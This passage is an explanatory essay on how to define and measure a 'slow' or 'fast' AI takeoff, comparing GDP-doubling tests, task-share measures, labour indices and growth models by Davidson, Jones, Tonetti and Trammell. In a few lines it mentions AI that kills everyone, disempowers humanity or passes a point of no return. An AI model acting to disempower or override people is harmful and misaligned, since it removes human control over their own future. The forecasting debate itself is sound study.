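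Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, disagrees and expects world growth to stay near its usual rate until AI abruptly kills everyone (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He gives two reasons. First, small improvements in technology can cross a threshold, as when a nuclear pile goes from just below a self-sustaining reaction to just above it. Similarly, chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than a tenth of the impact. Second, regulation can keep new technology from raising output. Researchers can design a vaccine in a day, but most of the remaining time is spent getting permission to sell it. Building houses is often illegal, and he expects it to be just as illegal for AI.

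Christiano answered that there is plenty of room to improve factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and computers, and that the whole world is unlikely to forbid all of these improvements. He suggested a bet on whether gross world product would grow by 10% in some year before the end of the world. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude rebounds from a pandemic. He said that 10% growth clearly due to AI would look much more like Christiano's view coming true, though his own view did not rule it out. They did not agree on terms, partly because Yudkowsky could win only after the world had ended.

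Yudkowsky expects ordinary growth partly because of regulation, so such growth would fit his view whether AI was weak or was powerful but held back by regulation. A year of 10% growth would be informative, but its absence is little evidence of whether he or Christiano is right about the technology. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano himself puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

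The doubling test also has a purely arithmetical problem. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI can improve gradually for years while making up a tiny part of the economy, then dominate output very suddenly. A comment on the post works out when this would happen, assuming that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour. If human output is 1 and AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling happens when AI output goes from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was only 1/81, so the total went from about 1.01 to 2 over those years. With a little growth in human output, that is a full doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow.

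If AI output instead quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output comes when AI output rises from 0.5 to 2, taking the total from 1.5 to 3. In the four years before that, the economy grew by only about half. Christiano's test therefore counts this takeoff as fast, though AI output grew equally smoothly in both cases. The test shows whether AI output grows more than about threefold a year, which may be worth knowing but is different from whether people get a warning.

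Kokotajlo would rather define a slow takeoff by the conditions that make it safer: small failures that people can learn from, a variety of AI systems, many competing projects, widespread concern about the risks, and a world that is already visibly strange. All of these could be present even if growth jumped straight from 3% to 300%, because products take years to deploy. He admits this definition is imprecise but prefers it to a precise one based on the wrong thing.

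### Counting tasks instead

The post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* asks which statistics would have shown computers replacing typists. GDP did not show this change, but a count of tasks might have.

In his 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson measures the time from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily do 100%, which Open Philanthropy calls artificial general intelligence (AGI). He weights each task by its economic value in 2022. If drafting contracts accounts for 1% of the value of all cognitive work, then AI that could readily draft them adds one percentage point to the total, even if no law firm has bought it.

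His model starts with a very uncertain guess at how much computing power it would take to train AGI. His best guess is that training AGI would take 10,000 times as much "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as training AI that can do 20% of tasks. The model then estimates how quickly developers would get from that AI to AGI as spending rises and AI takes over more of the research. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, he gives a 25% chance that this takes less than a year, 50% that it takes less than three years and 80% that it takes less than ten.

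These are forecasts of capability. If the AI is safe to deploy, he expects actual use to take about ten years to go from 20% of tasks to over 95%, because of ordinary delays, resistance from workers and caution about handing over decisions. He also considers Kokotajlo's worry, giving about a 15% chance that AI will be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when the first AI capable of disempowering humanity arrives. He calls this estimate especially shaky, but thinks growth is more likely to come first because $3 trillion corresponds to automating only about 6% of cognitive tasks.

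The task measure answers the objection about slow deployment, but nobody can look up what share of tasks AI "could readily do". Researchers have built indices that measure something close to it. Exposure indices estimate which tasks in each occupation AI could do or speed up. They cover the whole economy, but they rely on judgement about what is possible. The Anthropic Economic Index measures usage by sorting people's conversations with the company's model, Claude, by type of work. A rise in its count of coding conversations could mean that people are producing more software, producing the same software with less typing, or abandoning many drafts.

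Performance indices test whether AI can do the work. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The index is much closer than GDP to what Davidson wanted to know. But freelance projects are only one kind of cognitive work, and the index doesn't weight them by their share of the economy, so 41.3% does not mean that AI has passed his 20% mark.

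None of these indices measures output. An agent can pass a test project even if no customer orders that kind of work from it, and customers who do order it may pay less for the same design. Output depends on how much of the work people buy, what else they need in order to use it, and what the replaced workers do next.

In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra moves towards a different measure, the number of years of progress, at the old human pace, that fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in one calendar year. She still considers world output important, but says it brings complications that her argument doesn't need.

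### Where things stood in late 2026

AI capabilities rose very quickly in 2026. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in September, and that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. In a September post, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

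American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). That is fast for the United States, but even if it lasted, the economy would take over 16 years to double. Part of the growth came from investment in building AI, which is separate from any productivity gained by using AI. Output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026), a growth rate at the low end of the range for the previous two years.

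Growth is nowhere near the 30% required by Davidson's 2021 standard. Christiano's test has no result yet, since neither doubling has happened, but it is starting to constrain forecasts. If the first one-year doubling were to begin in January 2030, the takeoff would count as slow only if world output doubled between the start of 2026 and the end of 2029. If output grows by 3% in 2026, it would then have to grow by about 25% in each of the next three years. Anyone who finds that implausible has to expect either a later one-year doubling or a fast takeoff.

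The growth figures can't show whether current models meet Cotra's definition, because most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Better reasons to doubt that they meet it are that the best agent still falls short of a professional on more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and that much of the economy consists of physical work that chatbots can't do. Karnofsky describes an AI that could automate nearly all of science, and an AI that leads a quarter of one company's research is some way from that.

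Kokotajlo's first premise, that new capabilities take time to affect the economy, would also explain the gap between capability and growth. His conclusion also depends on the length of a second delay, between dangerous capabilities and the point of no return, which can't be inferred from American growth figures.

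## Whether real GDP would register a transformation

Defining transformative AI by output growth assumes that a big enough change in technology would speed up real GDP growth. A simple argument for this assumption is based on robots that can build robots.

### Robots that build robots

Suppose robots can make everything people buy, and each one can also build a copy of itself in a year. If people save 30% of output, so that 30% of the robots' work goes into building new ones, the number of robots grows by 30% a year. Output grows at the same rate, because the robots make everything. In general,

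$$\text{growth rate} = \text{saving rate} \times \text{robots that one robot can build in a year}$$

minus the rate at which robots wear out. If the robots also keep improving, growth accelerates. Today's machines don't start this process because they need people to run them, and building more machines does not produce more people.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the growth models behind this argument. It finds that automating all of production would raise growth dramatically, and that automating research would speed up the change but might not bring it about alone. In Davidson's 2021 report, which uses the same logic but includes research, more output pays for more AI workers, who produce both goods and ideas, and the ideas raise output again. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) lists his report among the works that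 find explosive growth possible, along with a 2023 paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, which researches AI trends.

Growth could go far beyond 30% if robots reproduced quickly. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Philip Trammell (2026) of Epoch AI uses biology to estimate the limit, noting that an octopus can have 250,000 offspring in a year. At that rate, with 20% of output saved, the robot workforce would multiply about 50,000-fold every year. Shortages of materials or energy could stop it much sooner.

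### When some tasks stay scarce

All of this requires robots to do everything. If people still have to do a few essential tasks, those tasks can limit the whole economy. This is a form of the Baumol effect, in which slowly improving goods take a growing share of spending and so hold back overall growth. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti call the slow tasks "weak links".

How much they matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and an unlimited amount of one still leaves output finite. Suppose the tasks that account for a share *s* of spending become free and unlimited, while the amount of every other task stays the same. In Jones and Tonetti's model, output then rises by a factor of

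$$(1-s)^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

When σ = 0.2, the model sets 1/Y⁴, where Y is output, equal to a sum with one term for each task. Each term's share of the sum equals the task's share of spending, and the term falls to zero if the task is in unlimited supply. If *s* = 50%, tasks that account for half of spending become unlimited, which halves 1/Y⁴. Y⁴ therefore doubles, and output rises by a factor of the fourth root of 2, or about 1.19.

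An unlimited supply of half of what the economy now pays for would thus raise output by 19%. The blog Conversable Economist reports the same figure from an article by Jones, for AI that replaces all cognitive labour. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) also gives 0.2 as the elasticity in Jones and Tonetti's paper. Jones and Tonetti's March 2026 draft instead assumes an elasticity of 0.3 and puts cognitive labour at a third of GDP, which happens to give almost the same result.

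The result is very sensitive to σ, as the formula shows for other values:

| Share of spending that becomes free | Rise in output, σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (about the share of software) | 0.5% | 2% | 6% |
| 50% | 19% | 100% | 700% |
| 95% | 111% | 1,900% | about 800,000% |

Jones and Tonetti have two reasons for choosing a low σ. First, most studies of how easily machines replace workers find an elasticity below 1, and σ should be lower still because those studies include the effect of firms handing new tasks to machines. Second, the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% even though computing power grew enormously, as one would expect if computers can't make up for a shortage of other things.

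The evidence doesn't settle the number. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), which Jones wrote with Korinek and other colleagues, uses 0.5 and cites estimates ranging from below one to above one. At 0.5, output doubles if the tasks that account for half of spending become free. The formula leaves the replaced workers idle, and output would rise further if they moved into the remaining tasks.

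### Acemoglu, Jones and Epoch AI

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares nine forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth, ranging from 0.1 to 30 percentage points. According to the article, Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT who has made one of the lowest forecasts, expects AI to raise American productivity by a total of 0.71% over ten years, partly because he thinks it will affect only about 5% of output. The article lists Epoch AI among those who think AI could automate research and cause explosive growth.

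Korinek and colleagues cover much of this range with scenarios for 2030, but they don't assign probabilities to them. In their modest scenario, AI makes American GDP 1.6% higher than it would otherwise be, slightly more than Acemoglu's estimate. In their extreme scenario, GDP is 32% higher and growth reaches 15% a year. They compare the extreme scenario with several models of rapid growth, including one by Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI.

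Jones's projections vary widely with how fast machines improve. In the March draft with Tonetti, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If machines everywhere improved as fast as those in the computer industry, growth would approach 10% by 2040, and income would become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always needed people. Newer simulations in the slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) raise the 2040 figure to 13%. The slides conclude that growth could explode, "but slowly".

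Jones and those who expect faster growth disagree mostly about timing. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at general physical work by about 2030, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. On this view, σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. Growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model once machines do every task, but they doubt that the last tasks will be automated quickly, citing examples such as rewiring an old building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

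### Large effects that GDP might not show

Acemoglu and Jones are making claims about how much the economy can actually produce. If half of all tasks became free and the economy could make only 19% more of what people want, GDP growth of 19% would accurately measure the gain. Other writers claim that AI could change life enormously while real GDP grew slowly. The two claims are easy to confuse because both imply unremarkable GDP figures, but in the second case the figures would understate the change.

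John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in the essay *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* that real GDP could look smooth even after a massive jump in AI. Goods carry less weight in real GDP as they become cheap, so growth comes to depend on the goods that have not become cheap. There will always be some, such as paintings by the old masters. Wentworth concludes that smooth real GDP in the past is no reason to expect AI to advance smoothly.

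This argument explains growth after the jump well, but it is less convincing about the jump itself. Chain-weighting uses spending shares from around the time of each change. If a good accounts for 10% of spending and its output doubles in a year, it still has much of its old weight that year, so GDP growth rises by several percentage points before the weight shrinks. A sudden improvement across half the economy would show clearly in real GDP growth.

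Wentworth would rather value output at fixed old prices, such as those of 1960, because he thinks this better shows how strange the future would look to someone from the past. In the comments under his *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025), Trammell replied that old prices are no better. For example, he said, if someone found a cheap way to make caviar and then built a car that ran on it, output at this year's prices could rise sharply, though the world would look much the same.

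Jess Riedel, another commenter, gave the real example of transistors. A transistor cost roughly $1,000 in 1949, and the world now makes almost a sextillion of them a year. At 1949 prices, a year's output would be worth nearly a trillion trillion dollars. Korinek and McKelvey's figure of $31 trillion for AI output at 2023 prices is so large because it also values later output at earlier, much higher prices.

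### A surge, then 1.5% growth

Trammell's 2025 post has an example in which automation makes people much richer, but GDP growth ends up lower than it started. At first there is only one good, so GDP grows at the same rate as its output, 2% a year. Then a new technology fully automates its production and makes a second good possible. People benefit less and less from extra units of the first good, but equally from each extra unit of the second.

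In a hypothetical economy with two goods, productivity in making each good grows by 30% a year, compounded continuously, for 14 years. People already have enough of the first good, so they put all the new capacity into the second. By the end they have 1 unit of the first good and about 66 of the second. The two goods have the same price, so the first takes about 1/67 of spending.

Productivity in making the second good then stops growing, while output of the first starts to double every year. Each doubling halves what an extra unit is worth, so people keep spending 1/67 of their budget on it. GDP growth is therefore

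$$\tfrac{1}{67} \times 100\% \approx 1.5\%\ \text{a year}$$

If nobody had invented the second good, GDP growth would have risen from 2% to 30% and then to 100%. Its invention makes people much better off but lowers growth to 1.5%.

GDP would still register the transformation in this example, because it grows about 67-fold in 14 years before it slows. A rate of 30% compounded continuously is about 35% a year, which passes Davidson's threshold in the first year. Anyone watching the figures would be misled later, if they took 1.5% growth to mean that the transformation had stopped.

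### String quartets

In an example from Trammell's 2026 essay, GDP growth slows after a new good is invented. An economy produces only food, and its output grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets, and once there are more than a few, their number grows by 1% a year. Food output still grows by 5%, but as food becomes abundant, people value extra food less and quartets take a larger share of spending. When quartets account for half of spending, GDP growth is 3%. As their share approaches 100%, growth approaches 1%. People still have as much food as they would have had without quartets, and they have music as well.

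This problem arises from how people's tastes change as they get richer, and GDP-B is meant to solve a different one. In Trammell's two-good example, the second good starts out just expensive enough that nobody buys any, so its arrival brings no uncounted benefit.

Economists call preferences homothetic when a person's spending shares depend on prices but not on income, so someone with ten times the money would buy ten times as much of everything. If everyone had the same homothetic preferences and statisticians measured quantities and prices continuously, real GDP would depend only on the amounts of each good, and a higher figure would always mean that people were better off. But people's actual preferences are not homothetic, since the rich spend a smaller share of their budgets on food than the poor do.

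Without those conditions, the GDP recorded at the end depends on the path the economy took. Suppose quartets take 90% of spending and their number stays fixed while output of food doubles. If food's share of spending stays at 10%, real GDP rises by only about 7%. In a country that never had quartets, the same doubling of food doubles real GDP. If the first country then loses its quartets, both countries have doubled their food output and produce nothing else. Yet the first country's recorded growth is far lower, and losing the quartets lowers it further.

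Trammell gives two reasons why inventing more goods might slow growth in practice. Researchers have to divide their efforts among more products, and producers may scale up a new good more slowly than one they already know how to make. As old goods become abundant, spending can shift to new ones that are still scarce. For example, anyone can open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, so people spend their money on new books. In one of his models, every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, but by then nobody spends anything on it, and GDP grows at a constant rate forever.

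GDP is still useful for ordinary comparisons. Trammell agrees that people are usually better off in countries, years and centuries with higher GDP. But he thinks that, between two technological paths the world could take by 2046, we should often hope for the one with slower GDP growth.

### Is this just the Baumol effect?

Riedel thought Trammell's two-good example was still basically the Baumol effect. He changed it so that the second good had always been available, with slower productivity growth than the first. People at first choose not to buy any, and GDP growth slows once they are rich enough to want it. Their tastes cause the slowdown, without automation or a new invention. Riedel saw no particular reason for such a change in tastes to coincide with AI, so he considered past growth a reasonable guide to future growth. He also expected rapid growth as long as some people have ambitions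 without a natural limit, such as exploring other galaxies.

Trammell was happy to call this a Baumol effect. People who use Baumol effects to predict slow growth usually point to something only humans can make, such as handicrafts, and critics reply that no such good looks important enough. In Trammell's version, however, growth can slow even when machines make everything. He also thought the timing need not be a coincidence, since technology that automates existing work could also make new goods possible. And if the economy grew by 30% a year, it would soon be thousands of times larger, so tastes would only have to change at some point during that growth.

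Riedel is probably right about the mechanism, but Trammell's reply is stronger on the forecast because nobody has seen what people buy when they are a thousand times richer. This uncertainty is more a reason to think growth is hard to predict than to expect slow growth. In the 2025 discussion, Trammell said he would be surprised if new goods alone cancelled out the boost from automation, and noted that they could add to it.

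### Even odds, and other things to measure

In August 2026, Trammell put the chance that GDP growth peaks at no more than ten times its current rate at about one half. He gives about a 1 in 3 chance that something in fixed supply holds it below that level permanently, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts or the human touch. If that doesn't happen, his central guess is growth at least a million times faster than today's, based on the octopus. But he is so uncertain that he still leaves a 1 in 4 chance of a peak no higher than tenfold:

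$$\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4}\times\tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

World output is growing at about 3% a year, so ten times the current rate is 30%, which is Davidson's threshold. Trammell's estimate therefore gives roughly even odds that the world never exceeds it. This is one economist's rough judgement, and it covers futures where some work still needs people as well as futures where machines do everything. Trammell adds that a government could remove some of the limits on GDP growth by banning things that robots can't multiply. If nobody could rent a beach or pay for human company, spending would move to goods that robots can multiply, and GDP growth would explode even though people would be worse off.

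Trammell doesn't expect any single number to replace GDP, and suggests different measures for different questions. Energy use would show how fast civilisation is expanding physically and using up the resources within its reach, though it would barely reflect a cure for cancer. To track how well off people are, he suggests improving a measure he developed with Jones, which combines interest rates with the value of a statistical life, a figure based on how much people will pay to reduce their risk of death. He thinks real GDP growth might be a reasonably good measure of how fast the world seems to be changing, provided that people's spending on a good roughly matches the attention they give it.
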